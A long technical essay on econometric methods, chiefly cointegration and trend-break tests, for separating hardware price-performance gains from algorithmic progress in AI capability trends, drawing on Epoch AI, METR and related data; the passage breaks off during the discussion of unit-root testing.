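# Separating hardware cost declines from algorithmic progress in AI capability trends: cointegration and trend-break methods

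## What has to be separated, and why rising trends make it hard

AI systems have grown more capable at a fairly steady pace for several years. Over the same period, the chips used to train them came to provide more computation per dollar, companies spent much more on each training run, and researchers found training methods that reach a given result with less computation. Separating these sources of progress is a statistical problem similar to growth accounting, in which economists divide a country's growth among capital, labour and a remainder they call productivity.

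Separating hardware cost declines from algorithmic progress matters mostly for forecasting. A capability trend driven by falling chip prices will slow when those prices stop falling, but one driven by better algorithms could continue through a hardware slowdown.

Econometrics has two families of tests that can help separate hardware cost declines from algorithmic progress. Cointegration tests check whether series that wander over time keep a stable relation to each other. Trend-break tests look for a date at which a series changed its pace. Researchers have looked for breaks in AI capability more than once, but apparently nobody has published a cointegration test on AI capability and compute prices. Both kinds of test require an exact statement of what the parts are and how they add up.

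### From dollars to effective compute

Training a language model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which adjust the model's internal numbers as it processes text. Training compute is the number of those operations, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). For example, a hypothetical company buys 10,000 chips at $30,000 each, for a total of $300 million. Each chip can perform up to 10^15 operations a second. The company trains a model for 90 days, and the chips do useful work at an average of 40% of their peak speed. Multiplying the number of chips by their average useful speed and the training time gives about 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

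The same product can be written in terms of hardware price-performance, which is the computing speed that a dollar buys (about 33 billion FLOP per second per dollar in this example). Training compute equals spending on chips, times price-performance, times duration, times utilisation (the fraction of peak speed that the run achieves). The "hardware cost decline" refers only to the rise of price-performance over time. A company that buys twice as many chips at the same price doubles its compute without any decline in hardware cost.

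Algorithmic progress enters as a multiplier. If this year's methods reach last year's result with a third of the compute, each operation now does the work of three. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this algorithmic efficiency, with the efficiency at some reference date set to 1. Because all the terms multiply, their logarithms add:

log effective compute = log spending + log hardware price-performance + log (training duration × utilisation) + log algorithmic efficiency

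This is an identity, so no data could refute it. In base-10 logs, a tenfold increase counts as 1, or one order of magnitude. Using logs also gives "share" a definite meaning, because each term's yearly growth makes up the same part of the total whatever order the terms are added in.

Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, argued that any serious model of AI progress should represent hardware as a separate variable. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained a series of image classifiers to the accuracy of AlexNet, a landmark system from 2012, and counted the operations each one needed. By 2019 the count had fallen 44-fold, while Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for hardware improvement, gave an 11-fold gain over the same period. Multiplied together, the two gains come to nearly 500-fold. For the largest experiments, where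 spending had also risen sharply, Hernandez and Brown estimated that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018, while compute alone grew 300,000-fold. Algorithms therefore contributed a factor of 25, or about a fifth of the total growth on a log scale.

"Spending" can refer to two different quantities. In the identity above, it means the purchase value of the chips a run occupies. It can also mean the cost of the run, which already rises with duration because using a chip for twice as long costs twice as much. An analyst who uses a series of run costs and adds a separate term for duration therefore counts duration twice.

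### Filling in the identity

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that keeps the main public databases on these quantities, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard reports that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49x a year since 2023. This example assumes that algorithmic progress is 3x a year, a round figure close to a common estimate for language models. In base-10 logs, the three rates are 0.70, 0.17 and 0.48. Compute and algorithms add up to 1.18, a 15-fold rise in effective compute each year. Cheaper hardware accounts for 15% of that log growth, the rest of compute growth for 45%, and algorithms for 41%.

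The 45% can be divided further. Epoch AI finds that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020. It also reports a slight upward trend in utilisation, 1.1x a year, based on only 22 models with data. That leaves about 2.2x a year for spending on chips.

| Term | Yearly factor | In base-10 logs | Share of total | Period behind the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware price-performance | 1.49x | 0.17 | 15% | 2023–2025 |
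| Spending on chips (remainder) | 2.2x | 0.34 | 29% | – |
| Training duration | 1.4x | 0.15 | 12% | since 2020 |
| Utilisation | 1.1x | 0.04 | 4% | since 2018 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3x | 0.48 | 41% | 2012–2023 |
| Effective compute | 15x | 1.18 | 100% | – |

(Shares do not sum exactly because of rounding.) Training-run costs provide a rough cross-check. Epoch AI estimates that they grow 3.5x a year, and multiplying that by price-performance growth of 1.49x gives 5.2x. This is close to the measured 5x, as expected if run costs already include duration.

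The rates in the table cover different periods, as its last column shows, so their combination may not match any single year. This is a particular problem for the hardware rate. Epoch AI fits a rate of 1.49x a year to twelve quarters of chip sales, with a 90% interval of 1.36x to 1.66x, but price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The hardware share in the table would be 2% at the earlier rate and 26% at the later one.

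For algorithms, the rate itself is uncertain. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of around 5 to 14 months. Halving times of 5 and 14 months correspond to gains of 5.3x and 1.8x a year, and to algorithmic shares of 51% and 27%. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long initial phase of learning from text, so it leaves out later improvements such as fine-tuning and step-by-step reasoning, which also affect a finished model's benchmark score. It does include gains from better training data, because the method cannot distinguish cleaner data from better use of the same data.

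Epoch AI also splits compute growth since 2018 into physical parts: hardware speed (1.41x a year), number of chips (1.69x) and training time (1.53x). Chip speed makes up about 27% of the combined growth in logs, but that share doesn't measure the decline in hardware cost, because a faster chip may also cost more. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of its P100 and costs about 5.5 times what the P100 cost at launch in 2016, in constant dollars. The relevant measure of the cost decline is performance per dollar, which rose about 37-fold between the two chips.

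None of these shares is a causal effect, because the identity records only how much each term grew, and the terms affect one another. Brundage noted a decade ago that software that spreads work over many machines lets people use more hardware, and that faster hardware lets researchers run more experiments, which speeds up the search for better algorithms. Cheaper chips may also draw in more spending. If chip prices had stayed flat since 2023, buyers would have changed their plans, perhaps by a lot, so we can't estimate what training compute would be today just by removing the price gains. Some of the progress the table attributes to algorithms might also never have happened.

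### Trends, breaks and what data can pin down

The rate of algorithmic progress used so far came from outside the capability data. Estimating it from that data means working with time series that mostly rise, and we need a few statistical concepts to know what we can infer from them.

A *deterministic trend* is a fixed function of time, such as a straight line, around which a series fluctuates. Suppose the trend line for a capability index is at 130 and rises 3.5 points a quarter, but a strong release puts the index at 133. If the trend is deterministic, the extra 3 points are temporary, and the best forecast for a year later is still 144.

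With a *stochastic trend*, the index moves each quarter from its current level by 3.5 points plus a random shock, rather than returning to a fixed line. The 3-point surprise therefore stays in the level permanently, and the forecast becomes 147. Statisticians say that such a series has a unit root, because the coefficient on its own previous value equals one. Shocks accumulate, so if a typical quarterly shock is 2 points, the series will typically be 8 points away from its steady-growth path after four years. Two unrelated series of this kind can drift in the same direction for years and look closely connected, so econometricians run formal unit-root and cointegration tests before they trust such a connection.

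A *trend break* is a date at which the level or slope of a trend changes. Epoch AI reports one in April 2024 in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. By its estimate, frontier models improved by about 8 points a year before then and about 15 afterwards. A straight line fitted to the whole period would show a pace between these two that matches neither period.

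Parameters are *identified* when only one set of values is compatible with the data and the assumptions. In the statistical model behind the ECI, the data alone do not identify them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) predicts a model's score on a benchmark from the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, multiplied by a slope for that benchmark. Doubling every slope and halving every capability and difficulty leaves each predicted score unchanged, as does adding the same constant to all capabilities and difficulties. The paper therefore assigns one benchmark, WinoGrande, a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. Like choosing Celsius over Fahrenheit, this is harmless because it does not affect the ranking of models or the relative sizes of the gaps between them. When separating compute from algorithms, however, a similar choice would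 fix the quantity we want to estimate.

*Collinearity*, a milder problem, arises when explanatory variables move so closely together that the data hold little information about their separate effects. Suppose a laboratory makes five releases. Four of them each introduce both ten times more compute and a new training recipe, while one changes only the compute. Any estimate of the effect of compute then depends on that one release, including whatever else was unusual about it. Something similar happened across language modelling. The 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues lists among its limitations that scaling and algorithmic improvements happened at the same time, which makes their contributions hard to separate.

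### One slope, two unknowns

Write K for capability, c for the base-10 log of training compute and a for the base-10 log of algorithmic efficiency. A common working assumption makes capability a straight-line function of log effective compute:

K = constant + γ (c + a)

The coefficient γ, the return to compute, is the capability gained from ten times more compute with algorithms held fixed. It also multiplies a, because a better algorithm is by definition equivalent to extra compute.

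Now let both terms grow along straight lines, compute by g_c orders of magnitude a year and algorithmic efficiency by g_a. Capability then also follows a straight line, with slope

s = γ (g_c + g_a)

An analyst can measure s from benchmark scores and g_c from records of training runs, but has to infer a as whatever makes the equation hold. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, γ and g_a. Solving for the rate of algorithmic progress gives g_a = s/γ − g_c, which has a value for any positive γ.

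The spread is wide when real rates are used. Epoch AI estimates that the ECI frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Training compute grows 0.70 orders of magnitude a year.

| Return to compute (γ), points per tenfold | Implied algorithmic progress | Compute's share of capability growth | Cheaper hardware's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11x a year | 40% | 10% |
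| 12 | 3x a year | 60% | 15% |
| 14 | 2x a year | 70% | 17% |
| 20 | none | 100% | 25% |

The rows fit the data equally well because they all predict the same capability at every date, and so have the same errors. More years of data along the same two lines would not tell them apart, and neither would a less noisy benchmark. The only bound on γ comes from the common-sense assumption that algorithms did not get worse, which means γ cannot exceed 20. As γ falls towards zero, the implied rate of algorithmic progress rises without limit.

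The last column shows how the ambiguity affects the estimated contribution of hardware. Price-performance growth is observable and taken here as 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, but its contribution to capability is γ times that, or 1.4 points a year at γ = 8 and 2.4 points at γ = 14. Entering price-performance and the rest of compute separately in a regression does not resolve the ambiguity as long as both rise smoothly, because it only adds another nearly linear trend.

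Published estimates show the trade-off. The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues models capability as k log compute + b, where k corresponds to γ and b rises as algorithms improve. They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models as 0.20, 0.18 and 0.12, in units of the paper's capability scale per natural-log unit of compute. The corresponding yearly gains in b were 0.26, 0.30 and 0.40, which implied algorithmic progress of about 4x, 5x and 20x a year.

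If compute grows about 4x a year, each family's total yearly gain is its k times the log of that growth, plus its gain in b. The totals for the three families are 0.54, 0.55 and 0.57 units a year, close to the measured frontier trend of 0.55. Although the totals are nearly identical, the estimates of algorithmic progress differ fivefold across the families, and they range from 1x to 50x once statistical error is included.

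Straight-line trends on a log scale are a realistic assumption for this problem. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the observation that compute and the time horizon both grew at constant exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. (The time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.) They then use a theoretical model of how investment in compute spills over into algorithmic progress to supply the equation that the data lack. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) notes a related problem with earlier estimates, which measure algorithmic progress over time. Because the compute of notable models grew by a regular 4.1x a year, a gain that depends on scale will look like a gain that comes with time.

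The equation assumes that a better algorithm is equivalent to the same multiple of compute at every scale, but some methods help only in large models, in which case γ changes over time. It also has no term for the compute a model uses while answering a question. Reasoning models use a lot of this compute, and any capability gained that way is wrongly counted as algorithmic progress in the term a.

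### What near-collinearity costs

Real series are never perfectly straight, so in practice the two unknowns are not strictly unidentified. An analyst can regress capability on log compute and on time, letting time stand in for algorithms, and software will return an estimate of γ with a standard error. How large that error is depends on how much log compute moves apart from time:

Var(γ̂) = σ² / [ Σ(c − c̄)² × (1 − R²) ]

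Here σ² is the variance of the noise in capability, the sum is the total variation in log compute around its mean, and R² is the share of that variation that time explains. The factor 1/(1 − R²) is called the variance inflation factor. If time explains 98% of the variance in log compute, the factor is 50, and the standard error is √50, or about 7, times larger than if time explained none of it. At 99%, the standard error is 10 times larger. At 100%, as in the case of the two straight lines, the formula divides by zero.

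Suppose the estimate of γ is 11 points per tenfold and its standard error would be 1 without overlap. The 95% interval would then run from about 9 to 13, which would put algorithmic progress in a useful range of roughly 2.4x to 7x a year. With a standard error of 7, the interval for γ runs from −3 to 25, which includes every row of the table above and some impossible values.

Collecting more data of the same kind is a slow remedy. The variance of an estimate is inversely proportional to the number of observations, so undoing a 50-fold inflation takes about 50 times as many. Epoch AI lists 13 reasoning models that set a new ECI record between September 2024 and June 2026; fifty times that is 650. A longer record also helps less than one might expect, because the formula's whole denominator equals the sum of squared departures of log compute from its own trend line. Another five years of smooth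 growth would add little to that sum.

Even the inflated standard error may be too small, because its formula is valid only if the noise in capability is independent from one observation to the next, which isn't the case under a stochastic trend.

### Where separate information can come from

Departures from trend offer one way to estimate γ. If compute in some year is 0.3 orders of magnitude above its trend line, capability should be 2.4 points above its own line when γ is 8, and 4.2 points above when γ is 14. Cointegration formalizes this idea for series with stochastic trends. The inference assumes that algorithmic progress did not also surge that year, which is a strong assumption because laboratories tend to save their best new methods for their biggest runs.

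Estimating γ also requires accurate compute data, because errors in the data bias the result towards algorithmic progress as well as making it less precise. If compute grows by 0.70 orders of magnitude a year for five years and time explains 98% of the variance, the typical departure from trend is a factor of only about 1.4. If the published compute figures are themselves typically off by a quarter, about half of the variance in those departures is error, and the estimate of γ shrinks by roughly half. A true γ of 12 would come out near 6, and the implied algorithmic progress would rise from 3x a year to around 40x.

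Trend breaks provide a cleaner second equation. If compute growth changes pace on some date while algorithmic progress does not, γ equals the change in the slope of capability divided by the change in the slope of compute. For example, if compute growth fell from 5x to 3x a year, capability growth would slow by 1.8 points a year with γ at 8 and by 3.1 points with γ at 14. If algorithmic progress changes pace at the same time, the size of that change is a third unknown, and the two equations are not enough to determine γ.

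The remaining approach is to set aside the aggregate series and compare individual models or methods. On a single day in February 2023, Meta released four sizes of its first LLaMA model, and in Epoch AI's table their ECI scores run from 96 for the smallest to 110 for the largest. Because the models came out together and share a training recipe, release date cannot explain the gap and algorithms can explain little of it. The 2025 estimates by Ho and colleagues use a k derived from families like this one. A researcher can go further by training an old and a new method side by side and counting the operations, as Hernandez and Brown did with image classifiers. Both approaches assume that a return measured on small or mid-sized models also holds at the frontier. The drop in k from 0.20 to 0.12 between two generations of one company's models is a reason to doubt that assumption.

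## Building the capability, compute and hardware price series

Estimating γ from departures from trend or from a trend break requires three series that cover the same years: capability, training compute and hardware price-performance. Building each one involves several choices, some of which matter as much as the choice of statistical test.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark makes a poor capability series because it is informative for only a few months or years. Early models all score near zero on it, and later ones all score near the maximum. The ECI combines benchmarks of different difficulty, using the statistical model that Ho and colleagues developed:

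score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. On the paper's scale, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81. On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 2.2 and slope 2, they would score 71% and 31%. With a slope of 6, they would score 94% and 9%.

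The paper fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, so many models have no benchmark in common and are compared through other models that were scored on benchmarks used for each. The difficulty of a benchmark that almost no model can do yet is hard to estimate, because scores near zero look much the same whether the benchmark is slightly or vastly too difficult. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

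As the WinoGrande example showed, the scores have no meaning until two constants are fixed. The published ECI appears to fix them by using two AI models as anchors. In Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150, and only these two entries lack an uncertainty interval. Comparing these scores with those in the paper gives about 24 ECI points per unit of the paper's scale.

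The anchors also affect the error bars, which show uncertainty relative to those two models. GPT-5.1, which scores very close to an anchor, has a 90% interval only 2.3 points wide, while GPT-4's is 9.3 points wide. Errors are also correlated across models, because a change to one benchmark's estimated difficulty shifts the score of every model tested on it. Epoch AI accounts for this by refitting its trend lines in 500 resampled versions of the index. An analyst could run a cointegration or break test on the same 500 versions and see how often the conclusion changes.

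The highest score in the September table, which predates that month's releases, is 162.48 for Claude Fable 5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Starting with GPT-4 in March 2023, only 18 models set an overall record, so any test on the ECI frontier has a sample size of 18. Four of those records are doubtful because they beat the previous best by less than one point, well within the error of the scores.

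### Time horizons

To estimate time horizons, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs AI models on the same tasks, and fits a logistic curve to each model's success rate against the log of human completion time. The 50% horizon is the completion time at which the curve crosses 50%. The formula resembles the one behind the ECI, but task difficulty is the log of a measured time, so the scale has a real unit.

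Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line from their capability estimates to the log of METR's time horizons. They used about 60% of the models for the fit, kept the rest for validation, and reported an R² of 0.85. On the fitted line, one doubling of the time horizon corresponds to roughly 4.5 ECI points.

However, METR regards time horizon measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. To locate a 50% crossing, it needs enough tasks that a model fails about half the time, and its suite has few very long ones. A model beyond 16 hours therefore provides only a lower bound, which an analyst cannot treat as a measurement in a regression. The ECI can keep measuring stronger models as long as people add harder benchmarks.

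### What a dollar of hardware buys

Most hardware series divide a chip's speed by its purchase price. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), for example, uses peak speed at 32-bit precision and purchase prices in 2024 dollars, and leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings. A rental price, such as a cloud provider's hourly rate, has to cover those costs and the provider's profit. It can also rise when the same chips become scarce. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) used rental prices for chips that had no clear sale price, such as Google's, and assumed a 40% profit margin.

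A quality-adjusted price also accounts for features other than speed. The usual method is to regress the prices of many chips on their features and measure how the price of a fixed set of features changes over time. Memory is the most important omission from a speed-only measure, because a chip that can't fetch data fast enough sits idle. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, speed doubled every 2.3 years but memory bandwidth only about every 4.1 years. An index that gave the two equal weight would show chips improving by 27% a year, instead of the 35% for speed alone.

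The estimates below all count speed alone. They differ from the price of a fixed AI capability, which also reflects better algorithms. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that this price fell 5x to 10x a year. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gives the lowest rate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of whole systems, including servers and networking.

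| Source | What a dollar buys | Period | Growth a year (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 estimate | 32-bit speed, machine-learning chips | 2010–2023 | 39% (27–54%) |
| Rahman | Speed, leading AI chips | to 2024 | about 30% |
| Pilz and colleagues | 16-bit speed, leading supercomputers | 2019–early 2025 | 36% (29–42%) |
| Pilz and colleagues | 8-bit speed, leading supercomputers | mid-2021–early 2025 | 37% (29–45%) |
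| Pilz and colleagues | Speed in the fastest format, leading supercomputers | 2019–early 2025 | 51% (43–60%) |
| Epoch AI, current estimate | Speed adjusted for number format, chips sold | 2023–2025 | 49% (36–66%) |

A chip's number format is how many bits it uses to store each value. Shorter numbers take less memory and circuitry, so the chip can process more of them. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and about 1,980 trillion at 8 bits. The gap between 36% and 51% in the supercomputer data reflects such changes of format. Over six years, that gap compounds to a factor of 1.9, about the gain from one switch from 16 to 8 bits. Such gains continue only as long as the industry can keep moving to shorter numbers.

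Epoch AI's current series removes the effect by multiplying speed by the number of bits, which gives an H100 the same rating in both formats. Training compute, however, counts operations regardless of how many bits each one uses. If laboratories moved from 16 to 8 bits over three years, the switch would increase their operations by 1.26x a year, and the price series would omit that gain. An analyst using the accounting identity would then attribute the gain to spending, and would estimate spending growth at 2.2x a year when it was about 1.7x. Some of the gain arguably belongs to algorithms, since Pilz and colleagues note that low-precision training also required algorithmic innovations. They add that developers usually don't report which format they used, so an analyst can't easily correct for it.

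Epoch AI's current series weights 24 chips by what buyers spent on them each quarter, and nearly all of its movement comes from shifts in spending between chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rose from zero to 79% of spending between the third quarter of 2024 and the end of 2025. Epoch AI uses one price throughout for most chips. The A100's performance per dollar rises from 0.63 to 0.65 of the reference level during 2023 only because inflation reduced the real value of its fixed price. The series therefore cannot show a price cut or a shortage unless Epoch AI has entered a new price for that chip, as it did each year for the H100.

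Prices also measure different things for different companies. Epoch AI prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, including Nvidia's profit, but Google's at roughly what Google pays its manufacturing partners. Partly for that reason, Google's TPU v6e appears about 2.5 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's GB300. An increase in Google's share of spending would therefore raise average price-performance even if no chip had improved.

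Estimating the cost of a whole system requires further assumptions. When a system's cost was not reported, Pilz and colleagues multiply the price of its chips by 1.64 to include the servers, by 1.23 to include networking, and by 0.85 to reflect a bulk discount. A system built with the hypothetical company's $300 million of chips would therefore cost about $514 million. They expect the true cost to be within a factor of three of their estimate in 90% of cases. An error that is the same every year does not affect a growth rate, but a discount that shrank as demand rose would look like slower hardware progress.

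### Missing compute figures

Training compute is the weakest series for recent models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic set all 11 ECI records in 2025 and 2026 up to September, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Claude Fable 5. None of the three routinely publishes training compute for its frontier models, so the figures for these record-setting models, where they exist, are outside estimates.

Public information identifies the hardware for only some training runs. Pilz and colleagues tried to match the 25 largest known training runs, as of March 2025, to supercomputers in their dataset. They found a plausible match for about half and official confirmation for about a third. Among the 2025 models, they linked xAI's Grok 3 to the company's Colossus system in Memphis but found no match for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and neither model set an ECI record.

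Even when the supercomputer is known, an estimator has to guess its utilisation and often the duration of the run. Pilz and colleagues assume 40% utilisation, but Epoch AI gives a range of 20% to 70% for machine-learning training, so the guess could be wrong by a factor of about two in either direction. When a developer doesn't state a run's duration, Pilz and colleagues estimate it from a regression on the durations of other large runs. This is reasonable for estimating average growth, but it pulls unusual runs towards the trend. An analyst estimating γ should leave out durations estimated this way, because the estimate of γ depends on departures from the trend.

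Training compute may be the wrong quantity for some records. Five of the 11 are "Pro" versions of OpenAI models, a label the company has used for versions that use more computation on each answer. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7, about three points above the ordinary GPT-5.5 released on the same day. If the two share a training run, that gap is equivalent to more than two months of frontier progress with no additional training compute, and a regression on training compute alone would attribute it to algorithms.

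### Which models, which dates, which dollars

An analyst could use all of the roughly 230 models in the ECI table instead of the 18 records. Developers made many of these models small on purpose, so their scores are a poor measure of the frontier unless the analysis also accounts for their compute. Using only the records introduces a different bias, because picking the highest of several noisy scores favours models whose errors happened to be positive.

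"Frontier" also refers to different groups of models. Epoch AI fits one capability trend to record-setting reasoning models and a separate one, of 6 points a year, to 10 record-setting non-reasoning models. Half of the non-reasoning models were behind a reasoning model when they came out. Epoch AI's compute trend follows the five largest training runs. A model can use a great deal of compute without setting a capability record, so the capability and compute trends may cover different models, but a regression needs both measurements for the same ones.

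The choice of dates affects the measured growth rate of compute. The ECI uses release dates, but the compute went into a model months earlier, so Pilz and colleagues subtract the training duration from the publication date. Suppose one training run uses five times as much compute as another and is published a year later. If the earlier run took 90 days and the later one 126, in line with training durations growing 1.4x a year, the runs started only 329 days apart. Compute then grows 5x a year by release date but 6x a year by starting date.

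Epoch AI counts chips when they are sold, but companies may install them some time later, so Epoch's series moves ahead of the hardware in use for training.

The main rule for prices is to treat inflation the same way in every series. Epoch AI's current estimate of growth in performance per dollar is 49% a year in constant dollars and 45% in nominal dollars. Combining the constant-dollar rate with nominal spending would overstate the growth in compute by about 3% each year. The choice of price index also matters. The current chip series adjusts for inflation using consumer prices, while Epoch AI's older series for leading data-centre hardware used an index of data-industry prices.

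### Hundreds of rows from 18 observations

Record scores arrive irregularly. Almost a year passed between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, but only 16 days between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. Standard time-series software expects evenly spaced data. Carrying the best score forward each day until a new model beats it would produce even spacing, but the 1,268 daily rows from GPT-4's release to 1 September 2026 would still contain only 18 observations.

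Carrying 18 scores forward to fill 1,268 daily rows adds no new measurements. If the software treats the rows as independent, standard errors will be about eight times too small, since the square root of 1,268/18 is 8.4. Carrying scores forward also distorts unit-root tests, which estimate how much of a departure from trend survives to the next observation. The score changes on only 17 days, so yesterday's value predicts today's almost perfectly. Relative to a trend of 14 points a year, the series falls by 0.04 points each day between releases and jumps at each new one. The test therefore mostly measures the release schedule rather than how long real shocks to capability last.

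A more serious problem is that a best-so-far series can never fall, even at the original 18 dates. If model quality varied randomly around a fixed level, an unusually good model would still raise the record permanently, just as a shock does in a series with a stochastic trend. A unit-root test could therefore indicate a stochastic trend that comes from how the analyst built the series rather than from AI progress.

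Drawing straight lines between records is no better. It makes the daily change constant for weeks at a time, and each day's value depends on a model that had not yet been released. Epoch AI's data file poses a similar problem because it includes more than 200 weekly trend values alongside the model scores. Those values come from a fitted line, so a test run on them would only recover that line.

More frequent data would not help much even if they were real. If half of a departure from trend fades in three months, 99.2% of it survives from one day to the next, which is hard to tell from 100%. Three and a half years contain only 14 such half-lives, however often capability is measured. It is safer to keep one row per release and model the gaps explicitly, or to use quarterly data and mark quarters without a release as missing. A state-space model, which treats capability as a hidden quantity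 observed only occasionally, can handle either format.

### Scales without a natural unit

A more basic objection to all of these capability series is that capability has no natural unit. The distances between models on the ECI depend on the assumption that all benchmarks follow the same S-shaped curve and differ only in its position and slope. Another curve might fit the scores about as well while stretching some parts of the scale and compressing others, so the ranking of models is more reliable than the distances between them.

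The time horizon is measured in human working time, but an hour of human work isn't necessarily a fixed amount of capability. METR estimated a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. In minutes, that increase was larger than all earlier progress combined. On the ECI, it was five points, a quarter of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A straight line on the ECI becomes an exponential curve in minutes, so whether progress is steady or accelerating depends partly on the scale.

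The implied rate of algorithmic progress depends on s/γ, the yearly gain in capability divided by the return to compute. If a new capability scale stretches the region around a score of 155 by a factor of two, both quantities double there and their ratio stays the same, so the split between compute and algorithms is unaffected. But if an analyst measures the two in different regions, for example by taking γ from LLaMA models that score around 100 and s from a frontier above 150, the result depends on how much the scale stretches one region relative to the other.

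Agreement between scales is also some evidence that a change in trend is real. A smooth change of units can bend a straight line, but it can't create a sudden corner at a particular date. Epoch AI reports that the ECI and some other measures all sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, and an arbitrary choice of unit is not enough to explain that. The measures could still share a flaw. The ECI joins older benchmarks to newer ones that focus more on reasoning, and METR's suite joins very short software tasks to much longer ones. If the harder tests separate models more sharply than the fitted curves allow, both scales could bend upwards at about the same time even if the pace of progress hadn't changed. Agreement is therefore stronger evidence when the scales come from different kinds of tests.

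### The usable data

The ECI frontier and the current chip-price series overlap for only 12 quarters, from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, and three of those quarters have no new capability record.

| Series | Span | Real observations | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI frontier | March 2023–June 2026 | 18 record-setting models | Score errors that are correlated across models |
| METR time horizon | 2019–2026 | One per evaluated model | Too few long tasks; unreliable above 16 hours |
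| Chip price-performance | 2023–2025 | 12 quarters, 24 chips | One fixed price for most chips |
| Supercomputer cost-performance | 2019–early 2025 | 57 leading systems | Costs uncertain by a factor of three |
| Frontier training compute | 2020–2026 | One per run with an estimate | Undisclosed hardware, duration and utilisation |

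## Testing whether capability and compute share a long-run relation

An analyst could estimate γ as the slope from a regression of capability on log compute. The regression would fit closely because both series rise, so the fit would be weak evidence that they are related. Cointegration tests offer a stricter check.

### Why a good fit proves little

Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, showed the problem with a simulation. They generated pairs of unrelated random walks, each 50 steps long, in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step. They ran 100 regressions of one walk on the other and tested each result at the 5% significance level. About 5 of the regressions should have shown a significant relation, but about three-quarters did. Granger and Newbold calculated that the t-statistic would have to exceed 11.2, rather than the usual 2 or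 so, to be significant at that level.

The usual test fails because it treats each residual (the gap between the data and the fitted line) as independent evidence. When two random walks are unrelated, the residual is itself a random walk, so it can stay on one side of zero for a long time, and 50 observations may hold only a few independent pieces of information. Adding explanatory variables makes the problem worse. With five unrelated random walks as explanatory variables, the test indicated a relation 96% of the time, and the average R² was 0.59. Longer samples don't solve the problem either, because the t-statistic does not shrink towards zero as the sample grows, according to the documentation for Estima's statistics package.

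Unlike those random walks, AI series clearly drift upward. The index in the earlier example gains 3.5 points a quarter plus a random shock of about 2 points. Over 14 quarters, a straight line accounts for about 98% of its variance. Regressing this index on an unrelated series with the same ratio of growth to shocks would typically give an R² of about 0.95. An R² of 0.95 between capability and compute would therefore be evidence of little more than steady growth in both.

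The Durbin–Watson statistic is close to 2 when successive residuals are unrelated and close to 0 when they persist. Granger and Newbold argued that a low value means the equation is wrong, whatever the R². They recommended also fitting the regression to changes in each series, which removed most of the false positives in their simulation. In one example they cite, a regression for British consumption had an R² of 0.99 in levels and about zero in changes.

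However, changes contain little information about whether two series stay together over the long run. Cointegration tests look for that information in the levels.

### How the tests work

Engle and Granger (1987), in *Co-Integration and Error Correction*, define two series as cointegrated if each has a unit root but some combination of them does not. For example, household income and consumption may each wander without limit while the gap between consumption and a fixed fraction of income keeps returning to its usual size.

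An analyst begins by testing each series for a unit root. The standard augmented Dickey–Fuller test regresses the change in a series on its previous level:

Δy_t = constant + b·t + θ·y_{t−1} + earlier changes + noise

Here Δ means the change since the previous period, and b·t allows for steady growth. The earlier changes account for short-lived momentum. If the series returns to its trend line, unusually high values tend to precede slower growth, so θ is negative. If it has a unit root, θ is zero. Failing to reject θ = 0 does not establish a unit root, because the sample may be too small. A single change in growth rate can also make a deterministic trend look like a unit root.

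Each component of the accounting identity needs its own test, because the parts of one technology's cost can behave differently. In *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010) found that the price of coal fluctuated with no long-term trend, much like a random walk. The cost of building coal plants fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until 1990 and then levelled off. If capability has a unit root and compute does not, the two can't be cointegrated, because compute has no stochastic trend to offset the one in capability.

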